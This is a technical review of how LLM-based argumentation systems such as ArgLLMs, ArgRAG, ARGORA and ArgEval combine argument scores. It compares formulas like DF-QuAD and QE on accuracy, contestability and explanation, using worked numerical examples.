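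Using a different set of arguments did help. Qnt-Arg creates an agent for each speaker in the debate, shows it what that speaker said, and asks for an argument from the speaker's perspective. At depth 2, each agent also writes one argument supporting and one attacking any of the first-level arguments it chooses. With a neutral prior and a single score per argument, as in ArgLLM, Qnt-Arg still reaches 72.37%, which is 7.7 points higher than ArgLLM at the same depth with the same formula. Some of that gain may come from having more arguments, since the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their number from that of their content.

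Those speakers' arguments carry a lot of information even without scores. Counting the first-level arguments for and against the outcome gives 71.82%. The version with a neutral prior and single scores does only about half a point better on these debates, even though it adds scoring, a second layer and the formula.

Han and colleagues didn't try a second gradual semantics on the debates, but they replaced the formula with a language model. The model received the same arguments, links, scores and prior as the complete Qnt-Arg and made the final decision itself. Accuracy fell from 78.41% to 75.07%, and to 73.92% when the model was given only the text of the arguments. Using a formula therefore helped here, but these results don't show whether DF-QuAD helped more than QE would have.

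In a debate about accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport, adding a second layer of arguments corrected the verdict. Decider gave the claim that the "For" side would win a prior of 0.385. Two rebuttals in the second layer weakened arguments against that claim and raised its final strength from 0.492 to 0.526.

### How arguments get their scores

The wording of the scoring prompt can matter more than the formula. Before their main experiments, Freedman and colleagues tested prompts with Mistral and Mixtral on 200 claims from each of two sets. With the argument-writing prompt they eventually chose and an estimated prior, average accuracy ranged from 59.1% to 67.5% depending on the scoring prompt. Part of that range comes from the prior, whose prompt also changed. With a neutral prior, accuracy ranged only from 59.0% to 61.3%.

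Individual results varied more. For Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, at depth 1 with a neutral prior and a different writing prompt, replacing the scoring prompt raised accuracy from 56% to 71%. Changing only the writing prompt changed accuracy by up to 12.5 points. The scoring prompt that did worst on average showed the model an argument without the statement it was meant to support or attack, so the model could not judge the argument's relevance.

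A system can also score arguments without asking the model for a number. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared the usual request for a percentage, called direct prompting, with three methods that generate ten versions of a text and measure how well they agree:

- Semantic entropy groups versions with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread across the groups.
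- Eccentricity uses a second model to judge which versions imply one another, and then measures how far they scatter around a common centre.
- LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, compares how strongly the versions imply or contradict one another.

Zhou and colleagues kept DF-QuAD throughout. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on Freedman and colleagues' three claim sets, with both depths and both priors, which makes 36 configurations of 500 claims. Direct prompting had the highest accuracy in 25 of them, including one tie, and was never significantly worse than the best method. These are the averages over all models, claim sets and depths:

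| Scoring method | Neutral prior | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| LUQ | 57.4% | 67.2% |
| Eccentricity | 50.8% | 64.4% |

Semantic entropy requires the model's internal probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-4o mini. On the other two models, it averaged 54.3% with a neutral prior, compared with 62.2% for direct prompting. With an estimated prior, it averaged 63.7%, compared with 64.6%.

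At depth 1 with a neutral prior, where the formula makes no difference, the best and worst scoring methods still differed by 7.8 to 23.6 points. The scoring method matters much less with an estimated prior, which cuts direct prompting's average lead over LUQ from 7.0 points to 1.1. Poor argument scores then affect the result less because the claim already starts from the model's own estimate. That estimate always came from direct prompting, because the other methods can score only text that the model itself has generated.

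The comparison probably makes the other methods look worse than they are. Their raw results don't fall between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups evenly over that range. As a result, many arguments would get low scores even if nearly all of them were good. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step likely hurt accuracy. They also ran each configuration only once.

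A system's design can also set the base scores. ArgRAG, a fact-checking system that builds its graph from retrieved passages, gives every argument a base score of 0.5. Han and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, with five and then ten passages per claim. Replacing the uniform scores with a model's estimates raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points across the six settings. Weighting the links as well changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.0 points. In every setting, the best of these versions was still 1.4 to 9.2 points less accurate than DeepSeek answering directly from the same passages.

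### When every argument gets a high score

Jin and colleagues noticed that language models scoring arguments often choose exactly 0 or 1, and frequently give scores between 0.8 and 1.0 whatever the argument's quality. To counter both tendencies, ARGORA instructs the models to keep scores strictly between 0 and 1, give an adequate argument 0.5, and place most scores between 0.30 and 0.70.

Inflated scores affect the formulas differently. Suppose a model keeps arguments in the right order but squeezes the whole scale into the top fifth, so that 0 becomes 0.8, 0.5 becomes 0.9 and 1 stays at 1. Two invented cases show the claim's final strength before and after:

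| Case, with scores before inflation | DF-QuAD | QE |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.4; supporters 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4; attacker 0.5 | 0.570 → 0.459 | 0.597 → 0.851 |
| Prior 0.5; supporters 0.2 and 0.2; attacker 0.9 | 0.230 → 0.497 | 0.400 → 0.664 |

Inflated scores can change the verdict whether the formula uses a product, as DF-QuAD does, or a sum, as QE does. In the first case, inflation saturates the product, so three supporters together count for hardly more than the single attacker. Under DF-QuAD the claim therefore stays near its prior and the verdict changes from True to False, while under QE it remains True. In the second case, every score is close to 1, so adding them up is almost the same as counting arguments. Two weak supporters then outweigh a strong attacker, and QE's verdict changes from False to True. DF-QuAD's verdict stays False, but only narrowly.

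In an ArgLLM tree at depth 1, inflated argument scores make the prior more influential when the claim has one supporter and one attacker. If both arguments score between 0.8 and 1.0, their scores differ by at most 0.2. DF-QuAD can then reverse the initial verdict only if the prior is between 0.375 and 0.625, and QE only if it is between 0.48 and 0.52. With scores spread over the full range, either formula could reverse almost any prior. When the tree has an argument on only one side, inflation makes the prior less influential. For a claim with a prior of 0.8, raising a lone attacker's score from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the final score under QE from 0.64 to 0.44.

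The prior can be overconfident. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a claim's final strength and its truth value (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. For Llama 3.1 on StrategyClaim at depth 1, an estimated prior raised accuracy only from 59.4% to 60.0%. The Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.324 because the model's stated confidence made the final strengths more extreme.

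A confident prior has more influence under a formula whose output stays closer to it. The MArgE results fit this pattern. In MArgE's wide trees, DF-QuAD stays closer to the prior than QE does. Averaged over the two claim sets and two depths, the estimated prior raised accuracy by 13.7 points under DF-QuAD and by about 9 points under QE.

Keeping a confident prior might have helped Qnt-Arg slightly, though it isn't always an advantage. When Decider's confidence was at least 0.8 in either direction, the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. A formula that never reversed those priors would have produced eight more correct answers, raising the score on the whole test by 0.4 points. Nearly all the benefit of argumentation came from cases where Decider was less sure.

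### Why these numbers don't form a ranking

The differences of 23.6 points for scoring, 7.7 for the source of the arguments, 3.7 for the prior and 0.6 for the formula are not directly comparable, because they come from different models, tasks and trees and compare very different alternatives. One of the scoring methods, Eccentricity, averaged about 51% with a neutral prior on a set of claims, half of them true, so its scores were barely better than random. The formulas researchers have compared are all reasonable, but a badly designed one could reduce accuracy as much as a bad scoring method.

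Some changes also add new information. Decider's prior adds another model's judgement, and Qnt-Arg's agents draw on each speaker's words. Changing the formula adds no new information, so it should improve accuracy less.

Small effects are hard to separate from chance when a system generates its arguments again. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of Freedman and colleagues' work with the same claims, formula and direct scoring method, but corrected a flaw in the argument-writing prompt that could discourage a model from attacking a claim it believed to be false. For Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini, the two models used in both studies, accuracy differs between the studies by about one point on average and by at most 2.6 points. The average difference is roughly as large as the average effect of switching formulas. Applying both formulas to the same saved trees removes this variation, but it remains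 when a comparison of scoring methods generates new arguments each time.

In some systems, the formula can't be changed on its own. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* uses the same formula to train the model that scores the arguments and to reward the model that writes them, so both models are fitted to it. A new formula swapped in after training would be tested on arguments and scores fitted to the old one. Retraining the models would change the arguments and scores along with the formula.

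## What the guarantees of contestability and explanation cover

Freedman and colleagues support their claim that ArgLLMs are contestable with a proof about DF-QuAD. The proof guarantees that a correction to the argument tree never moves the claim's strength in the wrong direction, but the correction may leave the verdict, or even the strength, unchanged. The other common formulas meet the same guarantee, so it is no reason to prefer DF-QuAD. The formulas do differ in which corrections change a verdict and in which argument ranks as most important in an explanation.

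### What the proof establishes

The proof concerns two properties. Both distinguish pro arguments, which count for the claim, from con arguments, which count against it.

- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

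Read in reverse, the same properties cover lowering a score and removing an argument.

For the proof, suppose a user corrects an argument by raising its base score. Its attackers and supporters stay the same, so its final strength can't fall. If it supports its parent, the combined strength of the parent's supporters can't fall, because 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… never decreases when one of the strengths rises, so the parent can't get weaker. If it attacks its parent, the parent can't get stronger. Along the path to the claim, each support keeps the direction of the change and each attack reverses it. A pro argument's path contains an even number of attacks, so raising its score can't weaken the claim.

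The same reasoning applies to adding an argument. A new argument has no supporters or attackers of its own, so it would have no effect with a base score of 0. Adding it with a base score of 0.6 is therefore equivalent to raising that score from 0 to 0.6.

The result holds for trees of any depth and width, but not for graphs in which one argument reaches the claim by several paths. In those graphs, the same correction can raise the claim's score under one semantics and lower it under another. For example, an argument might support a claim with a base score of 0.5 and also support two of the claim's attackers, each with a base score of 0.2. If the shared argument's base score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the claim's final score falls from 0.309 to 0.305 under DF-QuAD but rises from 0.455 to 0.468 under QE.

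### A direction, not a verdict

In a tree, a correction can move a claim's score in the right direction without changing the verdict. For example, under DF-QuAD, a claim with a prior of 0.5, a supporter at 0.4 and an attacker at 0.9 gets a final score of 0.25. If a user shows that the attacker deserves only 0.5, the claim's score rises to 0.45, but the verdict is still False.

A correction may also have no effect, because both properties allow the claim's strength to stay the same. Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that an intervention "will have a measurable effect on the output", which is more than they prove for DF-QuAD. A formula that always returned the prior, whatever the arguments, would satisfy both properties. With a neutral prior, it would answer False to every claim.

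The properties exclude some formulas, such as the one that compares average strengths, but they don't separate the formulas that researchers use. The proof relies only on monotonicity, and Freedman and colleagues show in their supplement that QE meets the same conditions as DF-QuAD. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) report in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that the Euler-based and MLP-based semantics are monotonic too. SD-DF-QuAD and EBT also qualify, since both steps of each formula are monotonic. The theorem gives developers a reason to use a monotonic formula, but they need another reason to choose a particular one.

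### When every correction has to count

The supplement also defines strong versions of the two properties, under which raising or adding a pro argument must raise the claim and raising or adding a con argument must lower it. Freedman and colleagues state that QE satisfies the strong versions and DF-QuAD doesn't. They exclude one case, a claim whose final strength is already 1. Several other cases also break the strong versions under QE:

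- A claim with a prior of 0 and one attacker stays at 0 however strong the attacker becomes.
- An argument with a base score of 0 and one attacker stays at 0 too, so raising that attacker's score has no effect on the claim above. An argument with a base score of 1 and one supporter is stuck at 1 in the same way.
- A new argument with a base score of 0 changes nothing.

The strong versions hold under both QE and the Euler-based semantics if the claim and every argument between it and the correction have base scores strictly between 0 and 1, and any new argument has a score above 0. They therefore don't distinguish QE from the Euler-based semantics. They also don't guarantee that anyone can change a verdict, because under the Euler-based semantics a claim's final score never falls below the square of its base score.

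DF-QuAD satisfies the strong versions as long as all base scores are strictly between 0 and 1. A score of exactly 1 can break them by saturating the combined strength. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and attackers at 1 and 0.9. The attackers' combined strength is 1, and the claim finishes at 0.4. If a user refutes the weaker attacker and sets its score to 0, the claim stays at 0.4. A user who stops there will think the correction was pointless. If the user also lowers the remaining attacker from 1 to 0.7, the claim rises to 0.55 and the verdict becomes True. Both corrections are necessary for that verdict, since lowering only the stronger attacker would bring the claim to 0.415.

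Under QE, refuting the weaker attacker raises the claim's strength from 0.23 to 0.48, so the user can see progress. Under DF-QuAD, replacing the score of 1 with 0.99 would restore the strong property but wouldn't help the user much, because refuting the weaker attacker would raise the claim's strength only from 0.4005 to 0.405.

Freedman and colleagues note a narrower exception in a footnote, where they say that arguments stop affecting a claim once its strength is 0 or 1. This doesn't cover the example, in which an attacker has no effect while the claim is at 0.4. It also doesn't always hold, because under DF-QuAD a claim that an attacker has reduced to 0 can still rise if it gains a supporter. ArgLLM trees are too narrow for this kind of saturation, but the trees in MArgE, ARGORA and ArgEval are wide enough.

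### One dispute under two formulas

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5, two supporters at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters have a combined strength of 0.84, so the net support is 0.84 − 0.9 = −0.06, the claim's final strength is 0.47 and the verdict is False. Under QE, the net support is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, the final strength is 0.54 and the verdict is True.

The formula therefore determines who has to object. Under DF-QuAD, a person who believes the claim must get something changed, and under QE that burden falls on a person who rejects it. These are the single changes that would reverse each verdict:

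| Change | DF-QuAD, from False to True | QE, from True to False |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's score, now 0.9 | Below 0.84 | No score is enough |
| One supporter's score, now 0.6 | Above 0.75 | 0.3 or lower |
| New argument | Supporter above 0.375 | Attacker at 0.3 or higher |

Under QE, even if the attacker's score rises to 1, the net support is still 0.2 and the claim finishes at 0.519. Someone who rejects the claim therefore can't overturn the verdict by strengthening the best argument against it, and has to weaken a supporter or find another objection. Under EBT, which counts only the stronger supporter, the verdict starts at False, and the attacker's score has to fall below 0.6 to change it. Every formula satisfies both of the proven properties throughout this dispute.

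The same correction can also succeed under one formula and fail under another, even when both initially give the same verdict. With a prior of 0.8 and a single attacker at 0.9, QE and DF-QuAD both give False. If a user persuades a reviewer to lower the attacker's score to 0.7, the verdict becomes True under QE but stays False under DF-QuAD, where the score would have to fall below 0.375.

### Explanations change with the formula

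The tree with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 is compatible with either verdict, so a faithful explanation of the result has to include the formula as well as the tree. Most checks of these explanations don't examine the formula. In a 2025 study by Lindsay, Toni and colleagues, for example, legal experts reviewed 20 explanations from an ArgLLM and found that in 17 of them the arguments on the correct side were sound and faithful to the legal context. This finding doesn't show how the formula combined the arguments.

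For large trees, Freedman and colleagues suggest extracting shorter explanations, so that people need to check only the most significant arguments. Attribution methods do this by scoring each argument's contribution to the result. *CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) describes three kinds. Removal methods delete an argument and record how much the claim's strength changes. Gradient methods measure how fast the claim's strength changes as an argument's base score changes. Shapley methods, from game theory, average the effect of adding an argument over every order in which the arguments could be added. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues analysed methods of these kinds in *Contribution Functions*.

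All three need a formula to produce their numbers. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5 and attackers at 0.9 and 0.8. The attackers' contributions are:

| Method | DF-QuAD, attacker at 0.9 | DF-QuAD, attacker at 0.8 | QE, attacker at 0.9 | QE, attacker at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Gradient | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Shapley | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.17 |

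Removing the stronger attacker raises the claim from 0.01 to 0.10 under DF-QuAD and from 0.13 to 0.30 under QE. The attackers matter more under QE by this measure, but more under DF-QuAD by the Shapley measure. By the gradient measure, the stronger attacker matters twice as much as the weaker one under DF-QuAD, and the two matter equally under QE.

Judging an argument's importance by removing it is especially misleading when saturation makes arguments redundant. Under DF-QuAD, the two attackers together lowered the claim's strength by 0.49, but the effects of removing each one separately add up to only 0.13. Each attacker looks unimportant because the other alone would lower the claim's strength almost as much as both do.

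The formula can also change which argument ranks as most important, even in the smallest tree, where it can't change the verdict. For example, a claim with a prior of 0.5, a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.5 gets the verdict True under both formulas. Under DF-QuAD, removing the supporter moves the claim by 0.30 and removing the attacker moves it by 0.25, so the supporter is more important. Under QE, the effects are 0.10 and 0.13, so the attacker is more important. Someone who checks only the top-ranked argument would check a different one under each formula.

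Jin and colleagues explain ARGORA's answers by removing arguments. They delete the link between an argument and its parent, which also cuts off everything beneath the argument, and recompute the proposed answer's strength with the same formula. The change in strength is the argument's impact. ARGORA reports the direct reason with the largest impact, the argument with the largest impact anywhere in the tree, and the chain leading up from the most influential leaf. Jin and colleagues call this a verifiable causal attribution, but the causes are steps in the calculation, so it can't explain why a model wrote an argument or gave it a particular score.

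ARGORA also uses deletions to revise its own answers. The orchestrator rates the proposed answers from the discussion, without seeing the scores in the trees. If it prefers a different answer with enough confidence, ARGORA looks for a single link whose deletion would make that answer win under the same formula. It balances how well the result would match the orchestrator's ratings against how much the deletion would change other arguments' strengths, and deletes the link only if this improves on leaving the trees unchanged. An explanation of the revised answer would mislead if it left out this override, because nobody refuted the argument that lost its influence.

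Even the sign of a contribution can mislead. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) examines the contributions of groups of arguments. It gives separate counterexamples for QE and DF-QuAD in which one measure violates counterfactuality, the principle that removing arguments with a positive contribution should weaken the claim.

### What would have changed the decision

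A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have led to a different result. In *CE-QArg*, Yin and colleagues define it as a new set of base scores that gives the claim a desired strength under a given formula. They distinguish three versions, in which the claim reaches that strength exactly, passes it by no more than a small margin, or passes it by any amount. When a verdict depends on a threshold, passing the threshold by any amount is enough.

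In their example, a bank approves a loan if the final strength of approval is at least 0.5. Approval has a prior of 0.5. A high salary supports approval with a score of 0.3, but a high risk of layoffs, at 0.7, attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score attacks approval at 0.6, and a record of late payments supports the credit argument at 0.4. Under DF-QuAD, the final strength is 0.165, so the bank rejects the loan. QE would also reject it, at 0.415.

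The Shapley contributions under DF-QuAD are 0.0975 for the salary, −0.34 for the credit score, −0.0525 for the layoffs and −0.04 for the late payments. (Yin and colleagues print the last two the wrong way round.) Under QE, they would be 0.054, −0.118, −0.013 and −0.008. The order of importance is the same, but the answer to an applicant who asks what would have secured the loan is not:

| Single change | DF-QuAD | QE |
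|---|---|---|
| Raise the prior | No value is enough | To 0.61 |
| Raise the salary argument | No value is enough | To 0.98 |
| Lower the credit argument | No value is enough | To 0.07 |

Removing the layoffs or the late payments alone would not secure the loan under either formula. So an applicant under QE would learn of three changes that could each have secured it, while under DF-QuAD they would learn that no single change could have.

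Yin and colleagues prove that a counterfactual exists for any desired strength in a graph without loops under QE, DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics. The proof uses a solution they call trivial, which sets the claim's base score to the desired strength and every other score to 0. Because this solution ignores every argument for and against the claim, the theorem offers little to someone who wants to change the result by correcting an argument.

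Explanations of a change over time also take the formula as given. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) explains why one option overtakes another after someone updates the graph. In its example, the formula adds supporters and subtracts attackers, and selling a commodity has a final strength of 4 while buying it has 2. A new argument of strength 3 against selling lowers that option to 1, so buying leads and the new argument explains the switch. The paper's explanations consist of arguments that someone has added, removed or altered. A new formula can also reverse the order of two options, but it couldn't appear as the cause in such an explanation.

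### Disputing how much a reason matters

A person may accept that an argument is sound and still think it should count for less. Yin and colleagues (2026) allow for this by giving every link a weight between 0 and 1, which scales the argument's strength as in Qnt-Arg. For example, a viewer who cares little about acting could lower its weight in a film recommendation without disputing that the acting is good. The user changes only the weights, not the arguments, base scores or formula.

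Yin and colleagues prove that adjusting the weights can give a claim any strength between a minimum and a maximum, provided the formula is continuous. The claim reaches its maximum when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It reaches its minimum when these weights are reversed for the links that point directly at the claim and stay the same for all other links.

The theorem holds for all the formulas considered, but the range of strengths a user can give the claim depends on the formula. With a prior of 0.5, supporters at 0.6 and 0.6 and an attacker at 0.9, a user can move the claim anywhere from 0.05 to 0.92 under DF-QuAD, from 0.28 to 0.80 under QE and from 0.38 to 0.72 under the Euler-based semantics. A user can therefore move the claim to 0.2 only under DF-QuAD.

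In the paper's film example, the target score is outside the reachable range. The film scores about 0.83 under the MLP-based semantics, and a user wants 0.3. The film's two supporters have strengths of only about 0.17 and 0.12, and its one attacker has a strength of 0.02. Even with no weight on the supporters and full weight on the attacker, the film's score can't fall below about 0.77. Reaching 0.3 would require changing the film's base score, which the method doesn't allow.

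Their algorithm changes each weight slightly, recomputes the claim's strength, and then adjusts all the weights to move that strength toward the target. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, tests the algorithm on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size. It always reached the target under QE, DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics, sometimes after restarting from different weights. However, the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, which depends on the formula. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can find suitable weights when they exist, but not that they exist for the result a user wants. An operator could give the algorithm a different formula, but a user's objection changes only the weights.

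### Corrections that carry over to other cases

Dejl and colleagues call ArgEval's reuse of corrections "global contestability". They define a method as globally contestable if it has a faithfully interpretable mechanism and disputing part of that mechanism in one case can improve performance on other cases of the same kind. This condition is weak because it requires only that improvement be possible, so a particular correction may still make other cases worse.

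ArgEval users may change four things: the list of options, the general argument trees with their scores, the facts that the model extracts about a case, and the definitions of those facts. The formula is not one of them, although it would fit the definition of contestability because it is part of the mechanism and changing it would affect every case at once. All the argument-based methods in the experiments used DF-QuAD as their formula.

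Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They built the trees from four clinical guidelines and wrote 360 short patient descriptions. An oncologist helped set rules for which of nine treatments suited each patient, and these rules gave 3,240 labels. The version they chose for the case study ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and initially matched 80.1% of the labels.

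For one patient, ArgEval wrongly ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. The argument tree for the high dose contained two correct objections about elderly patients, but four supporting arguments outweighed them. Dejl and colleagues slightly raised the objections' scores and lowered the supporting arguments' scores until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the arguments were correct, but the model hadn't identified a tumour in the thalamus as unsuitable for surgery, so Dejl and colleagues clarified the definitions of two facts.

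These changes raised the match rate on the whole set to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 matching labels. That is the highest rate for any method using this model, but only about three labels ahead of asking the model directly. The result shows that an objection to one case can improve decisions on many others. But the researchers selected that one patient's case, and they chose this version because its performance was moderate. They didn't measure the two corrections separately, and they haven't yet tested whether clinicians would make equally good ones.

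The effect of such a correction also depends on the formula. In an invented example, a treatment has a prior of 0.5, four supporting arguments scored 0.6 each and two attacking arguments scored 0.8 each. DF-QuAD gives the treatment a score of 0.507. Lowering the supporting scores to 0.55 reduces this to 0.4995, just below the threshold of 0.5. Under QE, the same correction leaves the treatment at 0.63, and the supporting scores would have to fall to 0.4 to remove the recommendation. If a hospital corrected its argument trees under DF-QuAD and later switched to QE, some of the errors it had fixed could return.

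### Whether the formula escapes dispute

None of these methods treats the formula as something a user can dispute:

| Method | What can change | Is the formula included? |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs | Base scores, arguments and their links | No |
| CE-QArg | Base scores | No, the search takes it as given |
| Link weights (Yin and colleagues) | Weights of links | No, it stays fixed during a dispute |
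| ARGORA | Links, which the system deletes | No, the same formula recomputes the result |
| ArgEval | Options, general trees, case facts and their definitions | No |

This matters most to someone who accepts every argument and every score. In the dispute with two supporters at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.9, a user may agree with all three scores but believe that two fairly good reasons should outweigh one very good one. Under DF-QuAD, that user sees no wrong score to correct. They can get the verdict they want by lowering the attacker's score to 0.83, but they don't believe that score is right. The edited tree would then record a disagreement about the quality of an argument, when the user actually disagreed with how the arguments were combined. Anyone who later relied on that score would be misled about what the user thought of the argument.

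The best reply is that the formula is at least public and deterministic. Anyone who has the tree, the scores and the prior can read the equation, replace it with another and see whether the verdict changes, all with little effort. Nobody can inspect or replace how a language model produces a score this way. Dejl, Gorur and Toni's web application lets users switch between three formulas. On this view, the formula is the easiest part of the system to challenge, but researchers have left it out of their definitions of contestability.

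That reply is right about inspection, but contestability in Leofante and colleagues' sense also requires redress. Rerunning the tree under QE can show that the verdict depends on the formula, but not that DF-QuAD was wrong. If each party could choose the formula after seeing the results, a party who believes the claim would pick QE and one who rejects it would pick DF-QuAD. An objection to the formula therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on who benefits, and someone must have the authority to accept the objection for every case the formula decides.

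## What published systems say about their choice

Researchers who build these systems usually name their formula and present its equations, but they seldom give a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. When they explain a single verdict, they don't say what another formula would have produced. The fact-checking paper ArgRAG discusses the choice most fully, but it omits the best argument for its own formula.

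### How ArgRAG reaches a verdict

Many fact-checking systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and a language model uses them to answer. The documents may be irrelevant or contradict one another, and the model's answer may not follow from them. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retrieval but uses a QBAF to make the decision.

ArgRAG retrieves five or ten passages about a claim. The claim and every passage get a base score of 0.5, so no passage starts out more credible than another. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and ArgRAG drops the irrelevant ones. The model then reads the remaining passages together and lists the pairs that reinforce or contradict each other. Each pair gets an arrow in each direction. QE computes the final strengths, and the verdict is True if the claim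 finishes at 0.5 or more. If every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG asks the model for a verdict without using an argument graph.

In the paper's example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. Passage 1 reports that caffeine speeds up reactions, passage 2 that coffee improves attention, and passage 3 that caffeine does not improve reaction time. Two more passages, on dementia and antioxidants, are excluded as irrelevant. The other three have final strengths of 0.52, 0.61 and 0.39, and the claim has a final strength of 0.67. A user who thinks the study behind passage 3 is much better than the one behind passage 1 can set passage 3's base score to 0.9 and passage 1's to 0.1. The claim then falls to 0.46 and the verdict becomes False. Users can also change a passage from attacker to supporter or make it neutral.

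Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG with three OpenAI models on health claims, using Wikipedia as evidence, and on claims by US presidential candidates, using Reddit discussions. It scored 83.5% to 89.8% on the health claims and 80.1% to 81.3% on the political ones. The same models without any documents scored 82.6% to 84.0% and 72.5% to 77.1%. The other retrieval methods almost always did worse than using no documents at all. (Han and colleagues later found ArgRAG less accurate than a newer model that answered directly from the same passages.)

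The arrows between passages improved accuracy, especially on the political claims, but made the results more sensitive to prompt wording. They can also greatly amplify a small majority. Suppose three passages support a claim and two contradict it. With no arrows between passages, the claim finishes at 0.60 under QE. If every passage also supports the others on its side and contradicts those on the other side, the claim finishes at 0.93.

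### What loops do to the formulas

Two-way arrows create loops, which ArgLLM trees never have. Passage 1's strength depends on passage 2's and vice versa, so a single pass from the leaves to the root can't compute them. The usual method starts from the base scores and recalculates every strength repeatedly until they stop changing.

Repeated recalculation sometimes never settles on final strengths. Suppose six passages give different death tolls for the same disaster, so each contradicts the other five, and each has a base score of 0.5. If all six have a strength of 0.4, each faces a net attack of 2, and QE lowers its strength to 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The net attack on each is then only 0.5, and QE raises its strength back to 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. Recalculation that starts from the base scores ends up alternating between these two values. Zhu and colleagues use a method from Potyka's 2018 work that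 treats the update as a continuous process and changes each strength in small steps. With this method, the six strengths settle at about 0.22.

This solves the problem but gives no reason to prefer QE, because DF-QuAD also oscillates on this example and also settles with small steps. The Euler-based semantics settles at 0.32 even with ordinary recalculation, so it would be the better choice here if convergence were the only concern.

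A better argument for QE concerns the values at which loops settle. Take two passages that support each other and have no other links. If both have base score w and final strength x, DF-QuAD requires:

x = w + (1 − w) × x

For any w above 0, the only solution is x = 1. Two passages that start at 0.01 therefore raise each other to full strength without further evidence. Under QE, the same two passages stay at about 0.01, and two that start at 0.5 settle at 0.65.

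This can reverse a verdict. Suppose three unconnected passages support a claim, two contradict it, and the two contradicting passages support each other:

| Formula | Each supporter | Each attacker | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | True |
| Euler-based | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | True |
| DF-QuAD | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | False |

Without the link between the two attackers, all three formulas would return True. In the coffee example, DF-QuAD would raise passages 1 and 2 to a strength of 1, lower passage 3 to 0 and give the claim a strength of 1, although every passage started at 0.5. A system in which passages can support each other has good reason to avoid DF-QuAD.

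### The reason given for QE

Zhu and colleagues write that the Euler-based semantics avoids the saturation of DF-QuAD but treats attacks and supports unequally, and that QE avoids both problems. They add that DF-QuAD has a conservativeness property that the other two lack, and that the relevance of each property depends on the application. They choose QE because it "satisfies almost all properties". Potyka, who introduced QE, is a co-author of the paper.

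Counting the properties each semantics satisfies is a weak way to choose between them when the relevance of each property depends on the application. It also doesn't favor QE uniquely, because the formulas with b between 1 and 2 satisfy both inertia and the principles that QE satisfies.

An appendix to the paper by Zhu and colleagues connects some properties to what users need, but one of these connections fails. Under neutrality, an attacker or supporter with a base score of 0 has no effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a user can reduce the influence of an irrelevant passage by setting its score to 0. That works only if nothing supports the passage. If the model has linked it, in mutual support, to a passage that starts at 0.5, its score rises to 0.21 under QE and to 1 under DF-QuAD. The Euler-based semantics, which Zhu and colleagues did not choose, serves the user best on this point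 because it never changes a base score of 0.

The ArgRAG paper also tests DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics. A chart without printed values shows only minor differences in accuracy, and the paper suggests that interpretability or the amount of computation could guide the choice instead. The design partly explains the similarity. When every passage starts with a strength of 0.5 and connects only to the claim, the side with more passages wins under all three semantics, so the three can lead to different decisions only when passages also attack or support each other.

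### What the papers disclose

Four of the papers compare as follows:

| System | Formula | Where the equations appear | Reason given | Other formulas tested | Who can change the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs | DF-QuAD | Main text | Users can contest its results | QE | Nobody in the original design, users in the later web application |
| ArgRAG | QE | Main text | It satisfies almost all properties | DF-QuAD, Euler-based | Not among the user's options |
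| MArgE | DF-QuAD | Footnote | Logical consistency | QE | The paper describes no such option |
| ARGORA | DF-QuAD by default | Appendix | None where the paper introduces the default | QE, Euler-based, SD-DF-QuAD, EBT | Whoever runs the system |

Qnt-Arg uses DF-QuAD for debates and QE for retrieved evidence. Using QE for evidence makes sense if the evidence graphs contain two-way links like those in ArgRAG, because DF-QuAD would let passages in a loop inflate each other's scores. However, the two formulas can return opposite verdicts from the same scores. ArgEval used DF-QuAD in its experiments, and its users can correct four things but not the formula.

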